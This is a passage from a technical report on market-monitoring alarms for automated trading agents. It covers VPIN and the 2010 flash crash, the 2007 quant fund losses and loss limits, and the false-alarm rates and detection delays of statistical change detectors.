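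Order-book data can also be hard to interpret in real time. In a speech published by the SEC, an official involved in the inquiry said the staff had trouble lining up quotes with trades even months later. The staff mostly worked minute by minute and may have missed shorter events. A monitor also matches trades to quotes to decide whether the buyer or the seller started a trade, and that step is central to the best-known order-flow alarm.

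### How VPIN works

In *The Microstructure of the 'Flash Crash'*, Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2011) proposed an alarm based on order-flow imbalance, called VPIN (Volume-Synchronized Probability of Informed Trading). They call order flow toxic when market makers lose money by unknowingly trading with better-informed people. Market makers who notice this may leave the market, so a high VPIN should warn that order-book depth is about to fall. That would make it more useful than a monitor that detects the fall only once it has begun.

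The calculation for the E-mini has three steps:

1. Divide trading into *buckets* of 40,000 contracts each, about a fiftieth of an average day's volume. A bucket fills quickly when trading is heavy and slowly when it is light.
2. Split each bucket into buying and selling. The original method labels whole minutes. If the price ended the minute higher than the one before, all of that minute's volume counts as buying. If it ended lower, all of it counts as selling, and if it did not change, the previous label carries over.
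3. Take the gap between buying and selling in each bucket, ignoring its direction, and average it over the last 50 buckets.

As a formula, with V for the bucket size and n for the number of buckets,

VPIN = (1 / nV) · Σ |Bᵢ − Sᵢ|

A bucket with 26,000 contracts of buying and 14,000 of selling has a gap of 12,000, or 0.30 of its volume. If all 50 buckets look like that, VPIN is 0.30. VPIN moves slowly at first because it averages over about a normal day's volume. Replacing one balanced bucket with a completely one-sided one raises it by only 0.02.

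A later version in Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2012), in *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High Frequency World*, replaced the second step with *bulk volume classification*. It divides the volume of each interval according to the size of the price change:

B = volume · Φ(Δp / σ)

Here Δp is the price change over the interval, σ is the standard deviation of these changes, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Half the volume counts as buying if the price does not change, and 84% does if it rises by one standard deviation.

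### Did VPIN peak before the crash?

According to Easley and colleagues' 2011 paper, VPIN was in the top 10% of its past values by 11:55 a.m. on 6 May and in the top 5% by 1:08 p.m. By 2:30, two minutes before the fund began to sell, it had supposedly reached the highest level in the E-mini's history. López de Prado told Bloomberg that the measure could have predicted the crash two hours ahead.

Andersen and Bondarenko recalculated VPIN from a complete record of E-mini trades between January 2008 and July 2010. They confirmed that it rose steadily on 6 May, from below 0.40 in early trading to about 0.53 just before the crash. But it had passed 0.53 on 26 (4.3%) of the earlier days in the sample, and it peaked only after the crash had subsided. When they used bulk classification, VPIN had been higher on 49 earlier days (8.1%) than it was just before the crash.

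Andersen and Bondarenko also argue that VPIN rises with the pace of trading whether or not orders are one-sided, and a simple calculation shows why. In normal trading a bucket takes about eight minutes to fill, so it contains about eight one-minute labels, which partly cancel out. If a coin toss decided each label, the imbalance would average 0.27. If trading runs four times as fast, the bucket contains only two labels and the average rises to 0.50. On 6 May, the staff report's figures imply that around 420,000 contracts traded from 2:41 to 2:44, enough to fill more than two buckets a minute. Most of those buckets would have contained a single label and so counted as completely one-sided, whatever the actual mix of buying and selling. When Andersen and Bondarenko separated the two effects, the trading pace explained almost all of the systematic variation in VPIN. When they labelled blocks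 of equal volume instead of whole minutes, high VPIN was associated with lower volatility.

Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2012), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, a comment on the paper of the same name, replied that they had not advocated the method or drawn the conclusions that their critics attacked. In their published rejoinder, also titled *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2014), they added that independent research and even the critics' own results refute the claim that VPIN does not work. They also shifted the argument from the size of VPIN's peak to its duration, saying that isolated higher readings in the past do not matter because on 6 May VPIN stayed above its 99% level for more than an hour before the crash.

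Andersen and Bondarenko (2013) answered this in *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute*. In their data, the original version of VPIN was at its 95.3% level an hour before the crash, not 99%. It had passed that level on 71 earlier days and stayed above it for at least an hour on 39 of them. The bulk version was only at 78.7%. They also point out that their published article covered both versions, so the complaint that they attacked the wrong method does not hold.

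VPIN produces about 50 values a day, so a level that only 1% of values exceed could be reached every other day if the high values were evenly spread. In practice they cluster, and Andersen and Bondarenko found that the bulk version of VPIN reached the 99% level on 3.1% of days, the 95% level on 8.4% and the 90% level on 16.2%. VPIN's inventors once illustrated its use with a temporary market halt at the 90% level, which would have stopped trading on about one day in six.

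A firm that wants lead time from VPIN would have to accept many false alarms. A trigger at the level VPIN reached an hour before the crash would have left ample time for a handover. If the flash crash is the only event that counts, it would also have raised false alarms on 71 days in under two and a half years. A trigger at 0.53 would have cut that to 26 days, but it would have fired only as the crash began. The exact numbers depend on the data and on where the first bucket starts, though small changes would probably not eliminate all 26 earlier false alarm days.

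A simpler measure did better than VPIN that day. Andersen and Bondarenko divided the VIX by its average over the previous 21 days. At 2:00 p.m. this ratio was close to its 99% level, while the bulk version of VPIN was near 80%. The ratio misses long periods of stress, as the last section showed for a similar rule, but it works for sudden stress. It does not measure order flow, so its success suggests that VPIN was mostly picking up turbulence that was visible in other data.

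Supporters of VPIN had also pointed to a large study at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, with which López de Prado was affiliated. The study searched 16,000 combinations of settings across many futures markets. With good settings, volatility was above average after 93% of VPIN alarms at the 99% level. Andersen and Bondarenko ran a similar test on the S&P 500 using only current realised volatility, and above-average volatility followed every alarm at the 95% level. They used one market and a one-day horizon, so the two results are not strictly comparable. Predicting above-average volatility is an easy test for either signal, since most turbulent afternoons do not end in a flash crash.

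Andersen and Bondarenko criticize VPIN, not the use of order flow as a source of warnings. A variant that let buying and selling in different buckets offset each other appeared to pick up the momentum of orders around the crash, but they advise against adopting any such measure until it outperforms readily available ones.

### VPIN as a trigger for halting single shares

*Evaluating VPIN as a trigger for single-stock circuit breakers* (Abad, Massot and Pascual, 2017) used 6,740 trading halts in 45 shares over 12 years, because one crash is too small a sample to judge an alarm. The halts came from the Spanish stock exchange, which replaces normal trading in a share with an auction of about five minutes when the price is about to move outside a set range. The study checked how many halts fell within a period that VPIN had marked as toxic, which began when VPIN reached its 99% level and ended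 when it dropped back through 85%.

VPIN flagged only 4.5% to 9.9% of halts, depending on the settings. This measure is partly unfair, because over half of the halts came from a limit on the price change since the last trade. A single large order can break that limit when few orders are waiting, and an average over a day's volume can't be expected to predict that. But even if every halt VPIN flagged were among the other 2,946, which followed larger moves since the last auction, VPIN would have missed more than three-quarters of them.

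The alarms were not much better. VPIN typically reached its limit after a sudden rise in trading volume, as one would expect from Andersen and Bondarenko's argument. Volatility often increased afterwards, but spreads were rarely unusual and depth did not change significantly. Shares in halts that VPIN had flagged had wider spreads and less depth than shares in other halts, but most of that difference vanished once Abad and colleagues controlled for the shares' earlier volatility. They conclude that halts based on VPIN could at most supplement price limits, and might often interrupt trading for no benefit.

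A firm that worries about market makers leaving would therefore do better to monitor order-book depth itself. It would lose any warning that order flow might give before market makers leave, but on 6 May depth still gave at least 11 minutes' warning. VPIN gave an hour more, but it raised an alarm on more than one day in nine.

### What happened when firms' systems paused

At about 2:45, as the E-mini hit its low, automated systems at many firms that traded shares stopped trading because prices had moved past the firms' own preset thresholds. Such pauses are meant to let traders and risk managers assess the market before they restart the systems.

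Those people then had to decide whether to restart. According to MarketWatch's summary, they first asked whether the prices were real, since a data fault can look like a crash. They also had to check their positions and losses for the day, and whether their systems could cope with the volume. Because so many kinds of securities were falling at once, some feared that there had been a catastrophe they had not yet heard about, and that their strategies "were not designed to handle" it. In this report's terms, they suspected that the market had left the validated range but could not tell from prices alone.

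Another worry was that exchanges might cancel trades later. If a firm bought a share at 70% below its price a few minutes earlier and sold a similar one to hedge, cancelling the purchase would leave the firm with only the sale, in a market that was rising again. After the close, exchanges cancelled trades at prices 60% or more away from those at 2:40, but at 2:45 nobody could have known what the threshold would be. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* notes that many other trades at badly depressed prices stood.

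Some firms widened their spreads and others offered smaller quantities, but a significant number withdrew completely. Those that switched to manual trading could cover only some of their usual securities, because volume had risen nearly tenfold. If a program quotes 500 stocks and a trader can follow ten, the firm stops quoting 98% of them after the handover, however good the trader's judgement is. A drill on a normal day would not show how few securities traders can cover at such high volume.

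Buyers and sellers returned once they had checked their data and systems, and most prices were back to normal by about 3:00, so the handover took some firms up to 15 minutes. That is longer than the lead time a depth trigger would have given the agent with a $200,000 limit, but these firms had stopped adding to their positions while they checked. Pausing is a cheap and effective fallback for a market maker with small holdings.

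### Private pauses and CME's pause

The same fallback did considerable damage to the market. The regulators' staff concluded that one firm's withdrawal may make little difference, but that a liquidity crisis can develop if many firms withdraw at once. Suppose 20 market makers each bid for 1,000 shares, and an order arrives to sell 5,000. If one of them has paused, the others can buy all 5,000. If 18 have paused, the remaining two buy 2,000, and the other 3,000 go to whatever other bids are left.

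The orders left in the order book on 6 May included *stub quotes*. Market makers had to post both a bid and an ask at all times, so when they did not want to trade they posted absurd prices, such as a bid of one cent or an ask of $100,000. Sell orders kept arriving, including many stop-loss orders, which sell automatically if the price falls to a preset level. Dealers who normally filled retail customers' orders themselves also began sending those orders to the exchanges. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their earlier levels. Much of this trading happened while the E-mini and SPY were already recovering.

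The firms' pauses coincided because their triggers responded to the same fall in prices. An ordinary back-test would not reveal this danger, because it replays a market in which the other firms behaved as they did at the time. Even if a firm tests its pause thoroughly and finds that it always reduces losses, it still won't know from the test what prices it would get if its competitors used the same rule.

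CME's Stop Logic Functionality halts trading in a contract for everyone for a few seconds to prevent a cascade of falling prices. When a single firm pauses, sellers keep trading against the remaining bids, but during CME's five-second pause nobody could sell, and buyers had a moment to place orders. Selling pressure eased and buying interest increased. Prices stabilised when trading resumed at 2:45:33 and soon began to rise, although the fund's program was still selling.

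The staff regarded the E-mini's recovery after the five-second pause as evidence that pausing a market can help, and US regulators later introduced pauses for individual shares. The evidence is only suggestive, because the E-mini had fallen more than 5% in under five minutes and might have recovered anyway as bargain hunters arrived. The pause also covered only the futures market, and the worst prices in individual shares came after it. Five seconds is far too short to hand control to a person, so any help must have come mainly from programs and from orders that people had already decided to place. A firm whose agent trades on an exchange with such a pause still needs a fallback for the minutes that follow.

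### The crypto crash of 10 October 2025

The crypto crash of 10 October 2025 repeated part of this pattern. After President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods, prices fell so quickly that exchanges closed about $19 billion of leveraged positions within a day, according to the data firm CoinGlass. Market makers pulled back while forced sales continued, and some prices on single exchanges diverged from the rest of the market. The token USDe, which is meant to stay at one dollar, fell to about 65 cents on Binance but stayed much closer to a dollar elsewhere. Unlike in 2010, much of the selling came from the exchanges' own liquidation programs, and no shared trading pause covered the main venues. Several exchanges also closed some traders' profitable positions to cover losses that others could not pay. A market maker hedged across two exchanges could lose one side of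 its hedge that way, much as a cancelled trade could have left a firm exposed in 2010.

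## August 2007: quantitative funds' own losses as the warning

In the second week of August 2007, the S&P 500 rose by about 1.5%. Over roughly the same days, some of the most consistently profitable hedge funds, which traded shares using computer models, reported losses of 5% to 30% for the month so far. The funds' own losses warned them of trouble when market-wide indicators gave little sign of it.

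### How a loss limit works

A loss limit stops an agent once its value has fallen too far from a recent peak. If V(t) is the agent's value on day t, the fall from the peak, or *drawdown*, is

D(t) = 1 − V(t) / (highest V so far)

and the trigger fires when D passes a set level, such as 10%. The rule needs no model of the market, and it responds to any kind of shift that costs money. But it can't fire until the agent has lost some. If a firm sets the alarm at the most it is willing to lose, the lead time is zero, so the alarm has to come at a smaller loss.

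An alarm at a small loss often fires by chance. If daily returns are independent and normally distributed, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the firm watches the drawdown continuously, the average time until it reaches D is

(σ² / 2μ²) · (eˣ − 1 − x), where x = 2μD / σ²

Suppose μ is 0.60% and σ is 2.08%, which are realistic for the borrowed-money strategy below. A 5% limit then fires after about 10 trading days on average even though nothing has changed, a 10% limit after 74, and a 20% limit after about 1,500, or six years. These figures depend heavily on the average profit. If trading costs consumed all of it, the 20% limit would fire after about 92 days. (Tests designed to detect a fall in average returns face the same difficulty.)

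### A simple copy of the funds' strategy

The quantitative funds were *market-neutral*, meaning that they bought some shares and sold an equal value of others *short* (they borrowed shares, sold them and had to buy them back later). Such a fund gains if the shares it bought do better than the ones it shorted, whichever way the market moves. Hedge funds keep their trades secret, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy of this general type.

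The simulated strategy buys yesterday's losers and shorts yesterday's winners. With N stocks, the amount it holds in stock i is

wᵢ(t) = −(1/N) · (Rᵢ(t−1) − Rₘ(t−1))

where Rᵢ is the stock's return and Rₘ is the average return of all the stocks. If the average stock rose 1% yesterday, the strategy buys a stock that fell 2% and shorts an equal amount of one that rose 4%. It profits when yesterday's moves partly reverse, as they often do when someone has sold in a hurry. In effect, it earns a fee for buying what others are rushing to sell.

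Khandani and Lo ran the strategy on daily prices of US shares from January 1995 to August 2007, with about 3,700 stocks in the final year. They ignored trading costs, which makes the profits unrealistically high, but they mainly wanted to compare periods. The average daily return fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.15% in 2006 as more money went into the same trades.

Funds made up for thinner profits by borrowing. The leverage ratio is the total value of a fund's bought and shorted positions divided by its own capital. A fund with $10 million at the ordinary US ratio of 2:1 buys $10 million of shares and shorts another $10 million. At 8:1 it holds $40 million on each side, so every gain and loss is four times as large. Khandani and Lo calculated that a fund needed leverage of about 8:1 in 2006 to match the strategy's 1998 return.

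### The week of 6 August

| Day | Strategy at 2:1 | Strategy at 8:1 | S&P 500 | VIX change, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +0.50% | +2.01% | +2.42% | −2.56 |
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% | +0.62% | −1.04 |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% | +1.44% | −0.11 |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% | −2.95% | +5.03 |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% | +0.04% | +1.82 |

The loss from Tuesday to Thursday was 7.6 times the standard deviation of three-day returns in 2006. Friday's gain was even more extreme, and the strategy lost only 0.43% over the week at 2:1 leverage.

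A market-wide trigger would probably have fired too late or not at all. The VIX fell on each of the first three days, so a limit it had not passed by the previous Friday would not have fired at any close through Wednesday. Thursday's jump could have triggered a low limit. The realised volatility estimate from the August 2024 example (decay 0.94, threshold 2%) would have reached only about 1.4% by Thursday's close if it had started at 1% on 27 July. A rule to halt the agent after any 2.5% daily fall in the S&P 500 would have fired on Thursday, but also on 3 August, when the strategy lost just 0.02%. If the earlier halt had lasted several days, it would have saved the fund a lot of money, but mostly by luck.

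The loss limit did better. At 8:1 leverage, the drawdown was 4.5% at Tuesday's close and 15.7% at Wednesday's, so an alarm set at 10% would have gone off by Wednesday's close. If the firm accepted a loss of up to 20% and Thursday's losses came at a steady pace, the fund would have passed 20% about two and a half hours after the market opened. Whoever took over would have had Wednesday evening and part of Thursday morning to decide, compared with minutes in May 2010.

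### Why the funds lost together

Suppose ten funds own the same 300 stocks and have shorted the same 300 others. If one fund needs cash urgently, it sells the stocks it owns and buys back the ones it shorted. This pushes down the prices of the first group and raises those of the second, so the other nine funds lose on both, while an index of all 600 stocks may hardly move.

Khandani and Lo think that one or more large funds began selling their holdings quickly on 7 August, perhaps because losses on mortgage investments had forced them to raise cash from whatever was easiest to sell. Other funds then hit their loss limits or their lenders' limits and cut their positions, which deepened the losses on 8 and 9 August. Prices rebounded once the selling ended.

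Several facts fit this account. Shares in general rose on Tuesday and Wednesday, so a broad sell-off cannot explain the losses on those days. Over the three days of losses, the simulated strategy lost 9.3% among the fourth-smallest tenth of companies and 3.5% among the largest tenth, and it made money among the smallest. Large quantitative funds had good reason to concentrate on medium-sized companies, because the biggest offered little profit and the smallest were hard to trade in volume. The rebound also fits, since bad news about the companies would probably have changed prices more permanently. Kane and Enos (2008), in *The Black Swan in Quantitative Equity*, also found that portfolios trading on different time scales, which are usually uncorrelated, moved together that week, with correlations above 80%.

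None of this evidence identifies a seller. Khandani and Lo had no access to the records of funds or their lenders, and they call their explanation tentative. Public reports of holdings are little help. *Statistically validated network of portfolio overlaps and systemic risk* (2016) looked for the event in such reports, but the reports listed only shares that funds owned, not those they had shorted, and the next reporting date was almost two months after the event.

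Khandani and Lo (2008) revised the account in a second paper, also called *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, using records of individual trades. They now dated the start of the selling to July, with a burst on the morning of 1 August and a longer one on 6 August, from the opening until about 1 p.m. They concluded that, from 8 August, hedge funds acting as informal market makers had probably withdrawn, as market makers did in the flash crash. They acknowledged that the first sales may not have been forced, since several managers could have chosen to reduce risk without realising how many others held the same shares.

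Another explanation is that strategies betting on prices to converge lose money when volatility rises. *The Nature of Alpha* (2011) considers this a contributing factor. It fits Thursday better than Tuesday or Wednesday, when the VIX fell. Khandani and Lo also point out that some funds lost heavily even though they normally gain from higher volatility. In *What's Going On with the Quant Hedge Funds?*, written on 11 August, the risk specialist Bookstaber (2007) guessed that high leverage was the first thing to blame. High leverage is compatible with a forced sale because it explains how fairly small price moves could make so many funds sell.

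### What stopping cost

The table below compares four decisions for a fund that began the week with $10 million. It assumes the fund traded at closing prices, paid no trading costs and kept its positions at a fixed dollar amount until it acted.

| Decision | Week's result at 2:1 | Week's result at 8:1 |
|---|---|---|
| Close everything on Wednesday | −$349,000 | −$1.40 million |
| Close everything on Thursday | −$635,000 | −$2.54 million |
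| Halve positions on Wednesday | −$196,000 | −$0.78 million |
| Hold through Friday | −$43,000 | −$0.17 million |

At 8:1 leverage, stopping after the second day of losses cost about $1.2 million more than holding, and stopping after the third cost about $2.4 million more. The ranking was the same when Khandani and Lo ran the strategy on the companies in the S&P 1500 index. At 2:1 leverage, their daily figures imply a loss for the week of 1.8% for a fund that held, 4.7% for one that stopped on Wednesday and 8.6% for one that stopped on Thursday. Kane and Enos describe the rebound as weaker than the losses, though, so real funds may have gained less from waiting.

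The alarm was arguably correct. The strategy had earned its profits in tests because stocks that had fallen tended to recover, but for three days they kept falling. This was a relationship shift, and the agent was outside its validated range. But the shift was so brief that the standard fallback, closing all positions, locked in losses that would mostly have disappeared within a day or two.

Nobody could be sure of that on Thursday evening. If Friday could only have brought another loss like Thursday's or the gain that actually came, holding would have made money on average as long as the chance of the gain was above about one in three. But another such loss would have left the 8:1 fund down 37% for the week, and many owners would refuse that bet even at good odds. A person did have some information that the agent lacked, because a study by the analyst Rothman, first released that Thursday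 and cited by Khandani and Lo, already attributed the losses to funds cutting their borrowing.

### Why borrowed money takes away the choice

A fund leveraged 8:1 may be unable to wait for a rebound, even if its managers expect one. The $10 million fund starts with $80 million of long and short positions combined. By Thursday's close its capital is down to about $7.5 million, so its leverage on the same positions has risen to 10.7:1. To return to 8:1, it has to close about a quarter of them at the worst prices of the week.

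The fund's lenders may not let it wait for a rebound. They can make a *margin call*, a demand that the fund provide more cash or reduce its positions. Khandani and Lo give the example of a lender that withdraws credit after a 20% fall in the portfolio's value. Because exchanges price shares continuously, even a momentary fall below that limit is enough to trigger the withdrawal. With 8:1 leverage, the fund would have passed the limit on Thursday, a day before the rebound. By Thursday's close, it would have been down about 13% for the week at 4:1 and about 6% at 2:1, so at either of those levels it could have waited.

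Some funds would have reached that point earlier. Khandani and Lo also simulated a portfolio that bought stocks priced low relative to the companies' accounting value and shorted those priced high. At 8:1 leverage, it lost 24% between the morning of 1 August and the close on 7 August, before the two worst days for the other strategy. The manager would probably have had to cut positions then, and the smaller portfolio could not have recovered the whole loss when prices rebounded.

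The same thing happened in the pandemic sell-off of 2020. Bloomberg's *Hedge Fund Investors Ditch Misfiring Quant Trade Losing Billions* (2020) reports that rigid risk controls forced many market-neutral funds to cut their borrowing at the height of the sell-off, which left them unprepared for the rebound. A firm that wants a person to decide whether to halt an agent therefore has to keep leverage low enough that its lender doesn't make the decision first.

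### Crowding and what an agent can see of it

A trade is *crowded* when so many investors hold similar positions that one investor's exit moves prices against the rest. The simulated strategy could not detect crowding because its only inputs were past returns. The further a stock fell below the average on Wednesday, the more of it the formula bought for Thursday, so as losses grew, the fund tended to increase its bets on the stocks that others were selling.

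A back-test through an earlier crisis would have been falsely reassuring. In August 1998, Russia's default caused huge losses at hedge funds that traded bonds, but Khandani and Lo found that their share strategy had only three losing days that month, the worst a loss of 1.6%. Much less money was in similar strategies then. By early 2007, the funds in one database that followed share strategies of this broad type managed over $160 billion. As with the pauses of May 2010, a back-test on old prices leaves out the effect of new competitors.

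Data on other people's trading did show signs of trouble. Khandani and Lo estimated how far trades moved prices, and found that a $5,000 trade on 26 July had the same effect as a $353,000 trade on 2 July. They also ran a version of the strategy that traded every five minutes. It returned an average of between 0.036% and 0.071% per five-minute holding on every day from 23 July to 3 August, then −0.013% on 6 August, when the daily version was still making money. A firm running such a fast strategy on a small scale alongside its main agent might have had a warning two days before the heaviest losses. But Khandani and Lo found these signs by looking back at a known event, and did not count how often similar signs had appeared before ordinary weeks.

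Measuring crowding directly requires data on what other investors hold. *Short Interest Crowding and Liquidity Crisis* uses daily figures on the number of shares sold short, which are available within a few days and mostly reflect hedge funds' positions. These figures are far better than quarterly holdings reports, but they cover only the funds' short positions and may still arrive too late for a three-day sell-off.

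Loss limits can make a crowded trade more dangerous. Large hedge funds now often divide their money among many teams. Hindustan Times' *Lessons from a miserable month for hedge funds* reports that many of these funds force a team to start closing positions once it has lost more than 5%, and may shut it down after 7.5%. In October 2026, a sell-off in technology shares and several political shocks pushed enough teams past those limits to cause forced sales. According to cash.ch's *Marktchaos* (2026), supposedly independent strategies suddenly lost money at the same time. Greg Eisner, head of the quantitative fund Engineers Gate, warned clients that funds keep rushing out of the same positions under stress. If ten teams at different firms hold the same shares and all must sell at a 5% loss, the first to sell may push the other nine over the limit. A firm can contribute less to this by cutting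 positions in stages, as in the example of halving on Wednesday, but it can't see how close its competitors are to their limits.

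## Tests of statistical change detectors at equal false-alarm rates

A 10% loss limit on the leveraged strategy of August 2007 would have been triggered by chance after about 74 trading days on average. With a statistical change detector, a firm can set the average time to a false alarm in advance, for example at 1,000 trading days (about four years), and then estimate how long a given shift will go undetected. At that setting, a standard detector takes about nine days to detect a doubling of volatility and about 240 days to detect that a good strategy has stopped making money.

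### Why the false-alarm rates have to match

Comparing the delays of two detectors is informative only if both raise false alarms equally often. Sankararaman and Narayanaswamy (2023) point out in *Online Heavy-tailed Change-point detection* that a detector that never raises an alarm has no false positives but an infinite delay. Raising an alarm every day would eliminate the delay but cause frequent false alarms. The weighted volatility estimate in the August 2024 example reacted to a tripling of volatility in about eight days, but its 2% threshold had no stated false-alarm rate, so it is hard to say whether eight days was good.

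Yu, Madrid Padilla and colleagues (2020), in *A Note on Online Change Point Detection*, give formal definitions. Suppose the data change after day Δ and the detector raises its first alarm on day T. Then

average run length = E∞(T)

detection delay = max(T − Δ, 0)

where E∞ is the average over data in which no change ever happens. One false alarm per 1,000 days means an average run length of 1,000. Some detectors instead cap the probability of ever raising a false alarm, at 5% for instance. That is a stronger guarantee, and Yu and colleagues' detector needs a threshold that keeps rising over time to meet it.

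### How the main detectors work

*CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, adds up the evidence that recent data fit a changed market better than the old one:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + log[f₁(x) / f₀(x)])

x is the day's observation, and f₀ and f₁ are its probability densities before and after the change. The alarm goes off when S passes a threshold. If the possible change is a doubling of daily volatility from 1% to 2%, and returns are normal with a mean of zero, each day adds 0.375x² − 0.69 to S, where x is the return in percent. A 0.5% return subtracts 0.6 from S, and a 3% return adds 2.7. Because S cannot fall below zero, a long calm period does not delay a later alarm.

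This version requires the firm to specify what the changed market will look like. Yu and colleagues' version does not. Every day it tries each possible split of the data so far into the first s observations and the rest, and calculates

D(s, t) = √(s(t − s)/t) · |mean of the first s − mean of the rest|

It raises an alarm if any split gives a large enough D. The drawback is that the detector has to go back over its past data every day.

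*Bayesian online changepoint detection*, which Adams and MacKay introduced in 2007, tracks how probable it is that the last change happened r days ago, for every possible r. Each new observation x updates these probabilities:

P(r + 1) ∝ P(r) · p(x | last r days) · (1 − H)

P(0) ∝ Σ P(r) · p(x | last r days) · H

H is the assumed chance of a change on any day, and p is the probability of today's value given the values since the last change. After 200 calm days, a run of 4% moves is very unlikely if nothing has changed, so the probability shifts towards small values of r. A firm might raise an alarm when the probability that r is below 10 passes 50%. The firm still has to measure the false-alarm rate by running the detector on data that contain no change, because the 50% threshold is not itself a false-alarm rate.

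A *hidden Markov model* assumes that the market moves among a fixed number of regimes. In *HQNN-CL* (2026), a forecasting system, there are three, each with its own typical combination of return and volatility, and the system ranks them from calm to turbulent. To monitor a market live, a firm updates the probability of each regime j every day:

p_j(t) ∝ f_j(x) · Σᵢ A_ij · p_i(t − 1)

where A_ij is the chance of moving from regime i to regime j. Take two regimes with volatilities of 1% and 2% and a 2% daily chance of switching. If the market was certainly calm yesterday, a 3% move today raises the probability of the turbulent regime to 23%, and a second one tomorrow raises it to 82%. The model's weakness is that it has to assign every day to a regime it already knows. A market in a state it has never been in before will usually be labelled as the nearest familiar one, which may be a regime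 the firm has tested.

*Two-sample tests* compare recent data with a reference sample, such as the period of the back-test. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

D = max |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)|

The two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of recent and reference returns. With 50 recent days and 1,000 reference days, a gap above about 0.20 has a 5% chance of arising by luck. If volatility doubles, the true gap is only 0.16 for returns but 0.32 for their absolute size, so a firm should test both. Running the test once every 50 days gives about one false alarm per 1,000 days, and running it daily on overlapping windows gives more.

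The last type of detector measures the *distance from the training data* in a model's internal representation, the short list of numbers into which a neural network compresses its input. If z is today's list, and z̄ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the lists from training, the squared distance is

d² = (z − z̄)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − z̄)

Saxena and Scheinker (2026), in *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems*, apply this to a simulated particle accelerator. A learned controller tunes the magnets while d² is below a threshold, and when d² exceeds it, a slower method that needs no model of the machine takes over. When they moved one magnet, which had never happened in training, d² grew with the size of the movement. They show this in plots but do not give a false-alarm rate. If z consists of three independent, normally distributed numbers, a d² threshold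 of 16.3 would give one false alarm per 1,000 observations.

| Detector | Input shift | Relationship shift |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM or Bayesian detector on returns or other inputs | Yes, in the quantity it tracks | No |
| CUSUM or Bayesian detector on forecast errors | Only if the errors change | Yes, once outcomes arrive |
| Hidden Markov model of returns | Yes, between regimes it knows | Only if it also models the link to outcomes |
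| Two-sample test on inputs | Yes | No |
| Distance from training data | Yes, if the representation preserves the difference | No |

Measuring distance from the training data does not detect a relationship shift like the pickup truck's, because the truck's age and mileage are still typical of that data.

To detect such a shift, a firm can run CUSUM on forecast errors. Ghezzi, Rossi and Trapani (2024), in *Fast Online Changepoint Detection*, fit a regression on a training period, apply it to new data and add up the errors:

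Q(k) = Σ (yₜ − xₜ′β̂), summed over the first k new observations

If the old rule still holds, the errors mostly cancel. If it has changed, they tend to accumulate in one direction until Q crosses a boundary. Ghezzi and colleagues found that no single boundary is fastest for both early and late changes, so they run several at once and raise an alarm when Q crosses any of them.

The sum can still miss a change that matters to a hedge. Suppose bonds used to gain 0.3% when stocks fell 1%, and now lose 0.3%. The old rule then overestimates bond returns when stocks fall and underestimates them when stocks rise, so the errors cancel. Multiplying each error by the stock return before adding it to the sum stops them from cancelling.

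### Two delays at one false alarm per 1,000 days

For a doubling of volatility, the delay follows from the CUSUM formula above. After the change, x² averages 4, so each day adds 0.375 · 4 − 0.69 ≈ 0.81 to the sum on average. This is the information per observation. A standard approximation, which Yu and colleagues trace to work by Lorden in 1971, is

delay ≈ log(average run length) / information per observation

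The natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.9, so the delay is about 8.6 days. With daily volatility at 2%, a $10 million position typically gains or loses about $200,000 a day, so an agent with a $200,000 loss limit could reach that limit long before the alarm.

With one-minute returns, the delay drops to about 16 minutes at the same rate of one false alarm per 1,000 days, if the doubling of volatility affects every return equally. The calculation uses log(390,000), or 12.9, because there are 390,000 trading minutes in 1,000 days. The estimate is optimistic because one-minute returns have more extreme values and regular patterns over the day, but it suggests that a firm should not rely on daily data to detect a rise in volatility.

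A fall in average returns is much harder to detect. Suppose an agent's average daily return is 0.1 standard deviations. Its annual *Sharpe ratio*, the average return divided by the standard deviation of returns, is about 1.6 (0.1 times the square root of 252), ignoring interest. Then the average falls to zero. For a fall of δ standard deviations, Siegmund's approximation for CUSUM is

average run length ≈ (e^(δb) − δb − 1) / (δ²/2)

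delay ≈ (e^(−δb) + δb − 1) / (δ²/2)

where b is the alarm threshold in standard deviations plus a correction of about 1.17. With δ = 0.1, a run length of 1,000 requires b ≈ 20.9, and the delay is about 240 days. If the agent trades $10 million with a daily volatility of 1%, it has by then missed about $2.4 million of expected profit. Minute-by-minute data would hardly shorten this delay, because each minute contains so little information about the average.

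The simpler formula gives a misleading answer for this shift. The information per observation is δ²/2, or 0.005, so the formula predicts a delay of about 1,380 days. That would be worse than an alarm that ignored the data and fired at random once every 1,000 days. The formula assumes that the sum has to climb to 6.9, which is a good approximation only when a typical delay is very short compared with the run length. With such a small shift, the sum moves so slowly that a threshold of about 2 already limits false alarms to one per 1,000 days. The error shrinks as the shift grows:

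| Fall in mean daily return, standard deviations | Delay by Siegmund's approximation, days | Delay by the simpler formula, days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 240 | 1,380 |
| 0.25 | 83 | 220 |
| 0.5 | 31 | 55 |
| 1 | 10 | 14 |

Accepting more false alarms shortens the detection delay. Raising the rate from one to five per 1,000 days cuts the delay for the smallest fall from 240 to about 93 days. For the doubling of volatility, it cuts the delay only from nine to about seven days, so the firm gains little from the higher rate in that case.

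### A simulated comparison of eight detectors

Both calculations assume that the firm knows what the market will look like after the change and that the change is immediate. Lyu and Lee (2026), in *Scale or speed?*, tested detectors without those advantages to find out whether *path signatures*, which summarise the shape of a price path, help to identify volatility regimes. A signature is a list of numbers calculated from the path. One of these numbers, for example, depends on whether the large moves in a 50-day window came early or late.

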